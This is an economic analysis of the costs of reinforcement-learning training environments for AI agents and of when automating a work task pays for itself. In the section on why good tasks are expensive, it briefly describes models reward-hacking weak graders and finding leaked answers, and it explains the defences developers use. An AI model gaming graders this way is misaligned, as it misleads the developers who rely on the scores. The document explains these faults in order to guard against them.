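Most public prices date from early 2026. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a simple website copy at about $20,000. Suppliers hire overseas developers to reproduce the pages of sites such as DoorDash, and AI labs train agents to navigate the copies. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, so it has probably spent several million dollars.

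Copies of complex products cost much more. One person told Barber and Denain that a faithful copy of a product such as Slack, a workplace messaging program, costs around $300,000. Developers can sometimes avoid this cost by running the real software, as ERP-Bench does with Odoo.

A training task, including its grader, usually sells for $200 to $2,000, though a few especially complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000. Two founders of environment companies said that a lab pays 4 to 5 times as much to be the only buyer, which makes sense if the supplier could otherwise sell the same task to four or five labs. Barber and Denain don't say whether the $200 to $2,000 range refers to exclusive sales, so part of the tenfold spread may come from contract terms rather than quality.

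Labs buy tasks in bulk. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and one founder said contracts often reach seven figures a quarter.

These prices may have risen or fallen since. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments, and they think Anthropic buys from more than a dozen of them partly to commoditise environments and lower prices. Investors may also be subsidising the suppliers. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports one such investment in July 2026. But labs want longer and more realistic tasks, which take more work to build. The early 2026 range is still a reasonable starting point for a forecast, as long as the forecaster tests both ends of it.

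### The computing bill

The best-known estimate of the computing cost comes from Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, used four inputs:

- Each attempt takes 500,000 tokens. In August 2025 the average was about 100,000 in Mechanize's experience, and Epoch AI had observed transcripts growing fivefold a year.
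- Each million tokens costs $15, the price xAI charged customers for text written by its Grok 4 model. A lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output at this price.
- The model makes 64 attempts at each task in a training run.
- The lab uses each task in five training runs.

An attempt therefore costs $7.50, so a training run costs 64 × $7.50 = $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. With the 100,000-token attempts of August 2025, five runs would have cost $480 per task.

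Erdil and colleagues conclude that labs should pay much more for tasks. Data and computing complement each other, so a lab that spends $2,400 on computing for a task and $100 on the task itself will waste much of the computing. They predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Prices in early 2026 were still mostly below that level. Mechanize would benefit if labs believed they should pay more.

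The argument depends on how much computing costs and how early a lab can spot a bad task. Suppose 50% of $100 tasks and 95% of $1,000 tasks are good enough to learn from. The table shows the cost per good task, including what the lab spends on bad ones.

| Computing | $100 tasks | $1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 per task | $5,000 | $3,579 |
| $100 per task | $400 | $1,158 |
| $2,400 per task, but only for tasks that pass a $60 trial | $2,720 | $3,516 |

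The expensive tasks are the better buy in the first row, as Erdil and colleagues argue. They lose this advantage if computing is cheap, or if eight trial attempts, at $7.50 each, are enough to identify every bad task before the full training run. Real trials miss some faults, especially graders that a model learns to cheat only after long training, so the case for expensive tasks is strongest where cheating is hard to detect.

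In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave a much lower figure for computing costs. He guessed that a lab might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard software task, at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's 320 attempts (five runs of 64) are well within his range, so the two figures differ almost entirely because of the cost per attempt.

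When a commenter asked about the gap, Greenblatt said it exists because labs also train on many smaller tasks, which use fewer tokens, and because the prices they charge customers could easily be three times their computing costs. The commenter noted that attempts at the hardest software tasks often use millions of tokens, and Greenblatt accepted that the gap narrows for those tasks.

More recent figures fall between the two estimates. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, ran five AI agents in sessions of about 45 minutes, which cost $0.50 to $5.77 each at September 2026 list prices. If an attempt at an office task costs about as much as one session, 320 attempts would cost $160 to $1,850.

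| Estimate | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Computing per training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, August 2025 | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, a year later | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt | $0.10 to $1 | 100 to 1,000 | $10 to $1,000 |
| Session prices, September 2026 | $0.50 to $5.77 | 320 | $160 to $1,850 |

The median cost among the five agents was $2.23 per session, or about $700 per training task. These figures exclude the cost of the computing needed to update the model's weights.

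The length of attempts affects cost at least as much as the price of tokens does. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), by the Sage-A1.5 Team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports an average of 45,000 tokens for the attempts used to train an earlier model. At Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens, 320 attempts of that length would cost $216, while 320 attempts of 2 million tokens each would cost $9,600. A forecaster should estimate the length separately for each kind of work.

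Greenblatt's point about marked-up prices looks stronger now. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, a ratio of nearly seven to one. At that ratio, $2,400 of computing at list prices would cost the company about $350.

But according to the same filing, customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply. While that lasts, every hour of computing used for training is an hour the company could have sold, so the list price is closer to the true cost of training. If chips become plentiful, the lower figure will be the better estimate.

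### Adding up a package

Suppose a lab needs one copy of an accounting program and 500 training tasks to train an agent to reconcile invoices. The table also includes an hour of checking per task at $100 an hour. The low and high columns use the ends of the early 2026 price ranges, and the middle column uses round numbers between them.

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the software | $20,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
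| 500 tasks with graders, at $200, $1,000 or $2,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Checking by the lab | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Computing, at $160, $700 or $2,400 per task | $80,000 | $350,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,550,000 |

The high total is about ten times the low one, even though every column assumes the same number of tasks. If the listed prices are for non-exclusive sales, a lab that bought exclusive rights would pay $5.2 to $6.5 million for the software copy and tasks in the high column, and the total would rise to about $6.5 to $7.8 million.

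The copy of the software in a training environment probably stays useful longer than the tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-time purchases that labs reuse for later models. A task stops being useful once the model can usually do it, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task when the model passes it around 70% of the time. A lab that wants to keep improving its agent therefore has to keep buying new tasks, but it can run them in the same copy.

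### Why good tasks are expensive

Greenblatt equates $100 with about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. At that rate, $200 to $2,000 pays for 2 to 20 hours of work per task. Writing the instruction probably takes only a small part of that time.

Graders take longer to build because they have to resist reward hacking over hundreds of attempts. Suppose a grader for an exercise with 50 invoices checks that the agent's file has 50 rows, real supplier names and a status for each invoice. A file that marks every invoice "matched" would get full marks. Luo and colleagues test for this fault by listing everything the grader checks and crossing out whatever a well-formed file of wrong answers would pass. All three of this grader's checks would be crossed out.

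A model can also get full marks by finding the answer instead of working it out. In programming tasks, it may look up later versions of the code, which already contain the fix. The Sage-A1.5 Team removes these versions before each attempt, blocks internet access, and restores what the grader needs afterwards. The team also submits an empty answer to each programming task to check that it scores zero. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes many rounds.

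Getting a task's difficulty right takes further work. Developers can't judge it reliably by reading the task, so they have to run the model on it. Even then, a task with a pass rate of zero may be hard rather than impossible. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail all of 64 attempts about 27% of the time (0.98⁶⁴). A second expert can show that the task is solvable by solving it without seeing the answer, but that adds hours of expensive time.

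The experts also need supervision. People who know accounting or law design the tasks, write example solutions and decide what should earn marks. Founders and researchers told Barber and Denain that finding such people is easier than managing them. A supplier has to keep contractors motivated, check their work, and make sure they aren't just having a language model do the work.

Programming tasks are cheaper to produce in bulk because programmers have already done much of the work of writing tasks and graders. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It kept only changes that came with tests, and after further automatic checks it had 21,336 training tasks, less than 5% of the starting number. Nobody had to write these tasks or their graders by hand. Accounting reconciliations don't come with automatic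 tests, so a developer who wants similar tasks for office work has to create the graders.

### Can agents build the environments?

Several research teams have generated environments automatically for about a dollar or less each. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports spending about $1 on each set of simulated software tools, plus $0.06 for each scenario that uses it. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports generating 1,118 imitation apps for $302, or $0.27 each. That count includes the roughly 17% of apps that failed the system's own checks, which the researchers kept.

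Stricter checks raise the cost of each accepted task. In *SCALECUA* (2026), a task must pass a set of rules, an AI judge and a test run, and each accepted task costs $0.93 to $1.01. In *EnactToM* (2026), which generates tasks to test agents rather than train them, a raw task costs $0.74, but only about one in 13 is kept, so each accepted task costs $9.70.

Most of these checks establish that a task works, but not that it is useful for training. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), for example, describes a system that accepts a new task only if its reference solution gets full marks from its grader. A task can pass this check and still be far too easy or too hard for the model in training.

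AutoDataBench checks difficulty as well. Luo and colleagues gave each agent an existing task from a public test of software work, scientific computing or business workflows, along with a record of DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts at it. The agent had 45 minutes to write a new task that would present DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same kinds of difficult decision. Each of the five agents did this 48 times.

A task counted as usable if DeepSeek V4 Pro solved it in one to four of six attempts and it had none of eight serious defects. These defects include a grader that doesn't check whether the answer is right, and a task that only changes the names and numbers in the original. Each agent produced between 5 and 10 usable tasks. The cost per usable task, including the cost of failures, ranged from $4.81 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $27.69 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

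The agents' overall scores were very low, between 0.097 and 0.184 out of 1. An unusable task scores zero, and a usable one is scored by how many of the intended decisions it brings about. The agents lost most of their points because 75% to 85% of the tasks fell outside the required difficulty range. The usable tasks scored well, with averages between 0.70 and 0.97.

Labs might accept some of the tasks that Luo and colleagues rejected. A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts has about a 74% chance of failing all six attempts, which would make the task unusable in AutoDataBench. But it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, which is enough for some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed.

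Luo and colleagues also raised Kimi K3's score from 0.184 to 0.541 by giving it three hours instead of 45 minutes. It produced about three times as many usable tasks, and the cost per usable task rose only slightly, from $11.88 to $12.62. Labs can therefore get more tasks by paying for more computing, but not at a lower cost per task.

The published costs leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts at the new tasks and the AI judge that looked for defects. With 45 minutes per session, Kimi K3 wrote more than five tasks for each usable one, so six attempts at each come to 32 attempts per usable task. At $0.50 an attempt, this adds $16 and brings the total to about $28. An hour of expert review at $100 would raise it to $128, which is still less than the cheapest tasks that suppliers sell.

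This price applies only to new versions of existing tasks. The agents started with the original task, its format, and a record of where the model did poorly. Luo and colleagues describe this as the simplest form of the job they could define. They also didn't test whether training on the new tasks improves a model.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) provides some evidence that checking environments carefully improves training. Researchers used language models to verify and repair automatically generated web environments, which took 18 minutes each on average. Agents trained in the repaired environments did better on other web tests than those trained in the unrepaired ones.

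### Growing a thousand tasks from a few dozen

Developers can still save a lot by paying experts for a small set of original tasks and having agents produce variations. The Sage-A1.5 Team expanded a few dozen handmade tasks into more than a thousand environments for professional work. One agent builds each new task with its grader and hidden answer, and another reviews it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third agent compares the new task with the one it was based on and rejects the new task if it has serious defects. Accepted tasks become the basis for the next round of variations.

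The team separated writing tasks from certifying answers because a model that did both could corrupt the scores. It then used the environments to collect successful attempts by stronger models, and Sage-A1.5 learned to copy those attempts. This use of the environments is easier than RL because copying requires only one good attempt at each task.

*CrossEnv* (2026) reports a larger expansion, from 100 environments to 51,566 possible tasks. Building the environments used about 4,000 tokens per task, or $0.06 at $15 per million tokens. This figure leaves out the cost of turning the possible tasks into finished ones and checking them.

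Such methods could cut the invoice package's cost by almost half. Suppose experts write 20 of the 500 tasks at $2,000 each, and agents produce the other 480 at $128 each, including an hour of expert review. The tasks and their checking would then cost about $101,000 instead of $550,000, and the middle estimate for the whole package would fall from $1 million to about $550,000. The lab would still have to pay for the copy of the software and the computing.

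The saving would be smaller if the variations were too similar. Erdil and colleagues argue that automatically generated tasks are less diverse and give weaker training signals. A set of 480 variations on 20 invoice exercises would probably miss some of the unusual cases an experienced clerk has seen. A lab could add more originals, but each would cost as much as about 16 generated tasks.

Greenblatt expected agents to help people build environments for some time before they could do most of the work alone. He guessed that an engineer needs a few days to build a good new type of environment. An agent might therefore need to complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which he expected around 2028. A forecast through the end of 2028 should probably assume that experts still create the original environments for each new kind of work.

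### What labs spend in total

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Its actual spending may have differed. If a package of one software copy and 500 tasks costs $600,000, as in the middle column, $1 billion would pay for about 1,700 packages, excluding computing costs.

Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's computing budget for research and development, which they put at about $19 billion for 2026. They expect spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments even at a smaller company such as Anthropic. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) puts OpenAI's total research and development spending in 2025 at roughly $19 billion, with only about half of it going to computing.

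Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, a rate of almost $12 billion a year. Spending $1 billion on environments would be about 8% of that. This is close to the rule of thumb in Village Global's *Request for Startups* that labs spend 10 cents on data for every dollar they spend on computing. That figure is weak evidence, because Village Global invests in startups and was looking for companies in this market.

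These totals don't settle the dispute over the cost of computing per task. A million tasks at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion. Training on them would cost $700 million at $700 per task, or $2.4 billion at Mechanize's figure of $2,400, and Anthropic's computing budget could cover either amount.

Spending on environments could grow a great deal if it keeps pace with spending on computing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI expects its training expenses to reach nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. Between 5% and 10% of that would be $22 billion to $44 billion. Labs may struggle to find enough good environments to spend that much on. One founder told Barber and Denain that his company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the required quality. Greenblatt expects spending on environments to stay around a tenth of spending on computing for RL, because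 there is an established industry for supplying more chips but not more good environments.

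## When a training environment pays for itself

An environment package pays for itself if the wages it saves, after running costs, come to more than its price before it goes out of date. In symbols, a package that costs F pays when

W × a × (1 − r) × d × H > F

- W is the yearly wage bill for the work task, across all the employers who might use the agent.
- a is the part of that work that agents can take over.
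- r is the running cost, as a share of the wages that agents replace.
- d is the share of employers who adopt the agent, counted by how much they pay for the work.
- H is the number of years the agent is in use.

Suppose a package for reconciling invoices costs $1 million, and 1,000 firms each pay clerks $80,000 a year for this work, so W is $80 million. Suppose also that agents can take over 70% of the work, running them costs 25% of the wages they replace, a quarter of the firms adopt them, and they stay in use for three years. The firms would save $80 million × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 3 = $31.5 million, far more than the package costs.

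Dividing F by everything except W gives the break-even wage bill:

break-even wage bill = F ÷ (a × (1 − r) × d × H)

In this example, the break-even wage bill is about $2.5 million a year. Halving a, d or H doubles it. An increase in running costs has a larger effect when they are already high. Raising r from 10% to 20% increases the break-even wage bill by an eighth, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the bill.

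The condition is a simplification and does not come from the research literature. It treats every year alike, so d has to be an average. If 10% of the market uses the agent in the first year, 20% in the second and 45% in the third, d is 25%. The condition also leaves out interest, which makes little difference over a few years. At a discount rate of 5%, five years of equal savings are worth about 4.5 years' savings today. Maintenance costs can be included by subtracting them from each year's saving.

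### One firm or the whole market

A firm that pays for a package alone can count only the savings on its own wages. The firm that spends $80,000 a year on invoice clerks would save $126,000 over three years, about an eighth of what the package costs. To break even, it would need to spend about $635,000 a year on clerks.

A developer that sells to the whole market can count everyone's wages, but it won't receive the whole saving, because employers need a reason to switch and a competitor may offer the same ability for less. If the developer captures a share s of the saving, the left side of the condition must be multiplied by s.

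| Who pays for the $1 million package | Yearly wage bill needed to break even |
|---|---|
| One firm, for its own use | $635,000 within the firm |
| A developer that sells to a quarter of the market and captures the whole saving | $2.5 million across the market |
| The same developer, capturing a fifth of the saving | $12.7 million across the market |

Developers would therefore not build some packages that would save more than they cost. If employers in the market together spend $5 million on wages for a task, the agent would save them about $2 million, but the developer would receive less than $400,000 of that. The employers could fund the package together if somebody organised them.

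Charging more doesn't solve this for the developer, because a higher price puts off customers. Suppose half of the market would adopt the agent if the developer took a fifth of the saving, but only a tenth would if it took three-fifths. The developer would earn 10% of the possible saving (0.5 × 0.2) at the lower price, but only 6% (0.1 × 0.6) at the higher one.

Forecasters should state which test they use to estimate the cost-effective share. The share is higher if the total saving only has to exceed the cost than if a developer has to make money.

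### Vision systems built for one firm

The best-known research on fixed costs predates capable office agents and concerns computer vision. Svanberg and colleagues went through O\*NET by hand and picked out 420 tasks that depend on sight, such as checking products on an assembly line. They surveyed people who knew each task about how accurate a system would need to be. They estimated the cost of building and running such a system for five years and compared it with what firms of different sizes pay people for the same work.

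Engineering was a large part of the cost. They assumed a system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or about $2.9 million over five years at their 5% discount rate. A firm would therefore have to spend about $630,000 a year on a single visual task just to cover the engineering, compared with the bakery's $14,000.

They found that firms could profitably automate 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks. Large firms account for most of this. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

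Making vision systems cheaper raised the share of work worth automating less than one might expect. When Svanberg and colleagues changed one cost at a time, for example by cutting the engineering bill by 80%, the share never rose above 33%. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it reached 49%. Firms pay from under $1,000 to over $100 million for a given vision task, so each tenfold cut in cost makes only some additional work worth automating.

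Sharing the systems made a much larger difference. If one system did each task for the entire US economy, automation would be cost-effective for 88% of the wages paid for vision tasks, even if the systems' costs didn't fall. Most of that gain would come from sharing a system among firms in the same narrowly defined industry.

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would soon share systems so widely. A system that finds broken bones in x-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, although O\*NET lists both under one task. Firms may refuse to hand over the data that a shared system needs. Suppliers also have to win customers one by one, and sellers of business software may close only about 20% of deals. In a simulation, much of the work becomes worth automating within a decade if the market for each system grows by 20% a year, but this takes several decades if it grows by 5%.

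*The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by members of the same team, argues that firms will therefore start with the tasks that are already profitable to automate, causing considerable disruption. In its account, progress then slows because the remaining tasks have to wait for new business models or much lower costs.

The 23% is a rough estimate because its engineering costs come from a single case study, of a time-series forecasting project that didn't involve images. The calculation also divides each worker's pay among tasks according to O\*NET's importance ratings, which are a poor guide to how long tasks take. A firm whose inspectors spend all day on one check would gain much more from automating it than these ratings imply.

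### Scale as an advantage for AI

In Lashkari and colleagues' theory of automation, the volume of work alone can determine whether a firm should automate. Suppose two factories each pay people $0.50 per inspection, and a vision system would cost $0.10 per inspection plus $400,000 a year in fixed costs. The system's average cost per inspection would be $0.14 in a factory that makes 10 million inspections a year and $0.90 in one that makes 500,000, so only the larger factory should buy it, even though the technology is equally good in both.

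Lashkari and colleagues estimated how a vision model's performance improves as researchers fine-tune it, which means training an existing model further for a particular use. They then had language models rate how complex each vision task in the economy is and how many errors are acceptable. They used these ratings to calculate how much computing each task would need, and calibrated their overall model to American firms' adoption of computer vision in 2023.

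Scale accounts for about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people, according to the May 2026 version of the paper. The figure was roughly three-quarters in the March draft. The change suggests that the exact figure depends on how the model is set up, but in both versions scale accounts for more of the variation than everything else combined.

The model projects that 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, will use computer vision by 2035. (This 23% is a share of firms and is unrelated to the 23% of vision pay in the earlier study.) These shares imply that the average adopting firm will have about five times as many employees as the average firm that doesn't adopt. Estimating d by counting firms will therefore give a much lower number than counting wages, which the break-even condition uses.

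Lashkari and colleagues also project that labour's share of income will fall and later recover. At first, firms readily replace workers with AI as computing gets cheaper. Once AI does the work where it can easily replace people, further price cuts mostly reduce what firms spend on AI.

### Why the last points of accuracy cost the most

So far a, the share of the work that agents can take over, has been fixed, but a developer can usually raise it by spending more on training. In the invoice example, each extra percentage point is worth $80 million × 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 3 = $450,000 to the adopting firms together. A developer that captures a fifth of this value should be willing to pay up to $90,000 per point. A single firm that spends $80,000 on this work and trains an agent only for itself should pay no more than $1,800 per point.

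Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to the vision tasks in the 2024 study. In their model, a firm chooses how accurate its system should be and leaves the remaining work to people. They measure that work by how much uncertainty the system leaves. Suppose a worker sorts parts into 16 equally common types, which takes four yes-or-no decisions. A system that narrows each part down to four types leaves two decisions, so it saves half the work.

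They fine-tuned vision models in 80 settings, with 2 to 500 image categories, 13 to 1,300 training images per category, and four model sizes. Performance improved predictably with more training, but by less and less. With two categories, the part of the error that depends on the length of training is inversely proportional to the number of training steps raised to the power 0.4. Halving that part takes 5.7 times as many steps, and quartering it takes 32 times as many.

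They then compared a small training run with a larger one that used 4 times the data, 5 times the steps and a model 20 times the size.

| Task | Labour saved, small run | Labour saved, larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Sort images into 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| Sort images into 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

A firm might stop early on the simple task because the small run already saves four-fifths of the labour, and the much larger one adds only 11 percentage points. The hard task gains more from the extra spending, but a quarter of the work remains.

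In the model, when each firm has to build its own systems, it is worthwhile to automate 10.8% of vision tasks, measured by pay, and most of that is partial automation. The percentage rises steeply when firms share systems.

| Who shares a system | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Full automation only, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 23% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| The whole US economy | 88% | 99.6% | 95.8% |

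The firm-level figure may be lower partly because Li and colleagues count only the visual part of each task, so automating it saves less in wages. For instance, a truck driver inspecting a vehicle also listens to the engine, which a camera can't do. The two studies also model the cost of accuracy differently.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this only for firms that build systems alone. If one system served the whole economy, full automation would cover 95.8% of the pay for vision tasks and partial automation less than 4%. Even if only firms in the same narrow industry shared a system, tasks accounting for 96.7% of that pay would be worth automating, and the partial systems would do 93% of the visual work on average.

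Even then, people keep the work that involves many different cases. Airport baggage screeners spend about 24% of their time on vision tasks, most of which involve no more than ten categories, and nearly all of that work is cost-effective to automate. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on tasks such as telling apart some 260 kinds of animal, and less than half of that work is cost-effective to automate. Office work varies in the same way. An agent can learn the ten most common kinds of invoice dispute fairly cheaply, but the hundreds of rare kinds each need their own training tasks.

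The estimates of partial automation are probably too high, because they assume a worker's time falls in proportion to the uncertainty. A radiologist who gets a shortlist of four diagnoses still has to open and examine the scan.

### When automated work produces training data

A package may be worth more than the wages it saves, because the agent's work can supply data for further training. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build an economic model of this loop. In the model, an AI system's productivity in a task depends on how much data it has from that task:

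productivity = f × data^η

Here f is a constant for the task, and η lies between 0 and 1, so extra data helps less and less. If η is 0.5, four times the data doubles productivity. Every unit of the task that the economy produces adds to the data, whether a person or an AI system does the work. Once AI becomes cheaper than labour for a task, firms switch, and the system keeps improving as they use it.

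Data from one task can also help with others. An agent that has handled a million real invoices has encountered many supplier names, tax codes and late deliveries, which should help it with expense claims. Farboodi and colleagues show that if such spillovers link all tasks, even indirectly through long chains, AI eventually takes over nearly all of them. Without spillovers, the outcome depends on how easily the economy can replace one task's output with another's. If substitution is very easy, investment may concentrate on tasks that already have plenty of data, with people continuing to do the rest.

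Training environments are used at the start of this process. Farboodi and colleagues note that AI companies now hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce data separately, because AI systems can't yet do some tasks well enough to generate any data by working. They call this a "cold start" problem, expect it to be temporary, and suggest representing it as a minimum amount of data needed before AI can do a task at all. If η is 0.5, a task with twice as high a hurdle needs four times as much data to clear it.

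On this view, a developer might sensibly build a package that loses money by itself. Suppose a package costs $3 million and the developer expects to capture $2 million of the savings. If the resulting data also cuts the cost of three neighbouring packages by $500,000 each, the total benefit is $3.5 million, which is $500,000 more than the package costs.

That depends on the data being useful and on the developer being allowed to use its customers' data, which the vision researchers also identified as an obstacle. A finished invoice doesn't show whether the agent matched it correctly, so somebody may still have to grade the work before an AI can learn from it. The model also doesn't account for data going out of date as tax codes and suppliers change.

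Farboodi and colleagues don't fit their model to real tasks or years, so it can't predict when tasks will be automated. In the model, if the stock of capital is fixed, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. The share that people do falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. For example, if the share were 50% after two years, 25% after four and 12.5% after eight, it would reach about 6% after 16. People keep these tasks, even where AI could do them, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. But the model also allows rapid automation early on, so the slow finish is weak evidence against large changes within five years.

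### What carries over to general agents

Svanberg and colleagues estimate that computing for a vision system costs at most about $0.40 per hour of human work it replaces, so r is close to zero and whether the system pays for itself depends almost entirely on the fixed cost. For the 8-hour office task that costs $200 with an agent and $480 with a person, r is 42%. A forecast for agents that focused on fixed costs, as the vision studies do, would therefore miss a large part of the total cost.

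The firm-level figures of 23% and 10.8% carry over least well because they assume that each firm builds its own system for each task, whereas AI labs train one model and sell it to everybody. The US wage bill is $10 trillion, or about $560 million for each of the roughly 18,000 rated tasks in O\*NET. That is more than 40 times the $12.7 million needed by the developer in the example, which captures only a fifth of the saving. An O\*NET task may need several packages, since a hospital's invoices differ from a builder's, but the average task could support about 40.

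General models also need less special training. Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to carry over between settings much better than vision models do, and they noted that firms already hold plenty of text to train on. They still thought models would need fine-tuning to learn facts about particular products. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* gives the example of a bank that has to fine-tune a chatbot on its private data before the chatbot can replace customer service staff. Agents have less need for this fine-tuning because they can often look up a bank's rules in its files while they work.

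Better general models make individual packages less valuable, however, because the a in the condition should include only the work that agents couldn't take over without the package. If the next general model could do 50% of invoice work without special training, and the package would raise this to 70%, then a is 20%. The break-even wage bill rises from $2.5 million to $8.9 million, so the developer has less reason to build the package even though agents can do more of the work. Using the full 70% would overstate how much the training is worth.

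The disadvantage of small firms is the part of the vision research that carries over best. A developer can spread the cost of a package over all its customers, but each customer still has to connect the agent to its own software, set permissions and teach staff to use it. Suppose this setup costs each customer $30,000. The firm that spends $80,000 a year on invoice clerks would save $126,000 over three years before paying for setup, so it should go ahead if the developer's price leaves it enough of the saving. A firm a tenth of that size would save only $12,600, which is less than the setup cost, so it should keep its clerk even if the agent were free.

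## How the estimate changes with environment costs

Applying the break-even condition to every computer-based work task shows how much paid work remains worth automating as packages get more expensive. The calculation below is only an illustration. Its prices come from the top of the early 2026 ranges, and most of its other inputs are guesses that readers can replace.

Suppose each work task needs one package, made up of 1,000 training tasks and five copies of business software. Each training task costs $2,000 to buy and $2,400 in computing, and each copy costs $300,000, so the package costs 1,000 × $4,400 + 5 × $300,000 = $5.9 million. This is about six times the middle estimate for the invoice package. Agents can take over half of the work (a = 0.5), and running them costs 30% of the wages they replace (r = 0.3). Employers who pay a tenth of the wages adopt them (d = 0.1), and the agents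 stay in use for two years (H = 2). The break-even wage bill is then

$5.9 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 2) = $84 million a year

The calculation also needs a list of tasks. About 10,000 of O\*NET's rated tasks don't need a body. Dingel and Neiman found that jobs people can do at home account for 46% of US wages. If these digital tasks account for the same share of the $10 trillion US wage bill, they average $460 million each.

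No public data show how unevenly those wages are spread across tasks, so the calculation assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the wage bills follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1.5 (in natural logarithms), half the tasks have wage bills below $149 million, and about two-thirds have wage bills between $33 million and $670 million. The 1% of tasks with the largest wage bills account for 20% of all digital wages.

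### When profit is the limit

If somebody builds every package that saves more than it costs, the share of digital wages in tasks with packages is

Φ((ln(median ÷ break-even) + σ²) ÷ σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation, 1.5, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, which any spreadsheet can calculate. With a median of $149 million and a break-even wage bill of $84 million, the number in brackets is (0.57 + 2.25) ÷ 1.5 = 1.88, and Φ(1.88) is 97%.

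About 35% of the work tasks fail the test, but they are small and account for only 3% of digital wages. If packages cost ten times as much, the tasks that pass would still account for 64% of digital wages. At 100 times the cost, only about 36 very large tasks would pass, and together they would account for 12% of digital wages.

Converting these figures into shares of all US wages means multiplying them by 46%, the part of the wage bill that pays for this work, and by a = 0.5, because agents take over only half of each task. The 97% becomes a cost-effective share of 0.97 × 0.46 × 0.5 = 22%. The adopted share would average about 2% over the two years, because the employers using the agents pay only a tenth of the wages.

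These results depend on many employers sharing each package. A firm with 100 employees who each earn $80,000 has a total wage bill of $8 million. If it built a package for its own use, d would be 1 and the break-even wage bill would be $8.4 million, so the firm would fail the test even if all 100 employees did only this work task. If they spent a tenth of their time on it, the agent would save $560,000 over two years, which would not quite cover the package even if it cost a tenth as much ($590,000).

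### When the budget is the limit

AI labs may not build every package that would pay for itself. Suppose they have $1 billion to spend, the amount Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year, and they start with the largest work tasks. They could then build about 170 packages, enough for 1.7% of the 10,000 tasks.

The share of wages in those tasks is Φ(σ − 2.12) = Φ(−0.62), or 27%, where 2.12 is the point on a standard bell curve that 1.7% of the curve exceeds. If packages cost a tenth as much, the same budget would buy about 1,700 and reach 71% of digital wages. If they cost ten times as much, it would buy 17 and reach 8%.

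| Cost of a package | Digital wages in tasks that pass the profit test | Digital wages that $1 billion reaches | All wages, profit limit | All wages, budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $590,000 | Nearly 100% | 71% | 23% | 16% |
| $5.9 million | 97% | 27% | 22% | 6% |
| $59 million | 64% | 8% | 15% | 2% |
| $590 million | 12% | Under 2% | 3% | Under 1% |

Raising the cost of a package from $590,000 to $5.9 million makes almost no difference to the estimate if profit is the limit, but cuts it by more than half if the budget is the limit. At $5.9 million per package, the smallest task the lab funds with its $1 billion has a wage bill of about $3.6 billion, over 40 times the break-even level. The lab then runs out of money with thousands of profitable tasks left, so each fall in package costs lets it fund more of them. When profit is the limit, lower costs add only tasks near the break-even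 level, which are too small to change the estimate much.

Two forecasters could therefore agree on every price and still differ by a factor of almost four, with estimates of 22% and 6% of all wages, because they assumed different limits. They should compare those limits before arguing about what a training task costs.

In this calculation, the $1 billion covers both computing and environments. If a lab had $1 billion for environments alone and paid for computing from another budget, each package would use only $3.5 million of it, so the lab could buy about 285 packages and reach 34% of digital wages.

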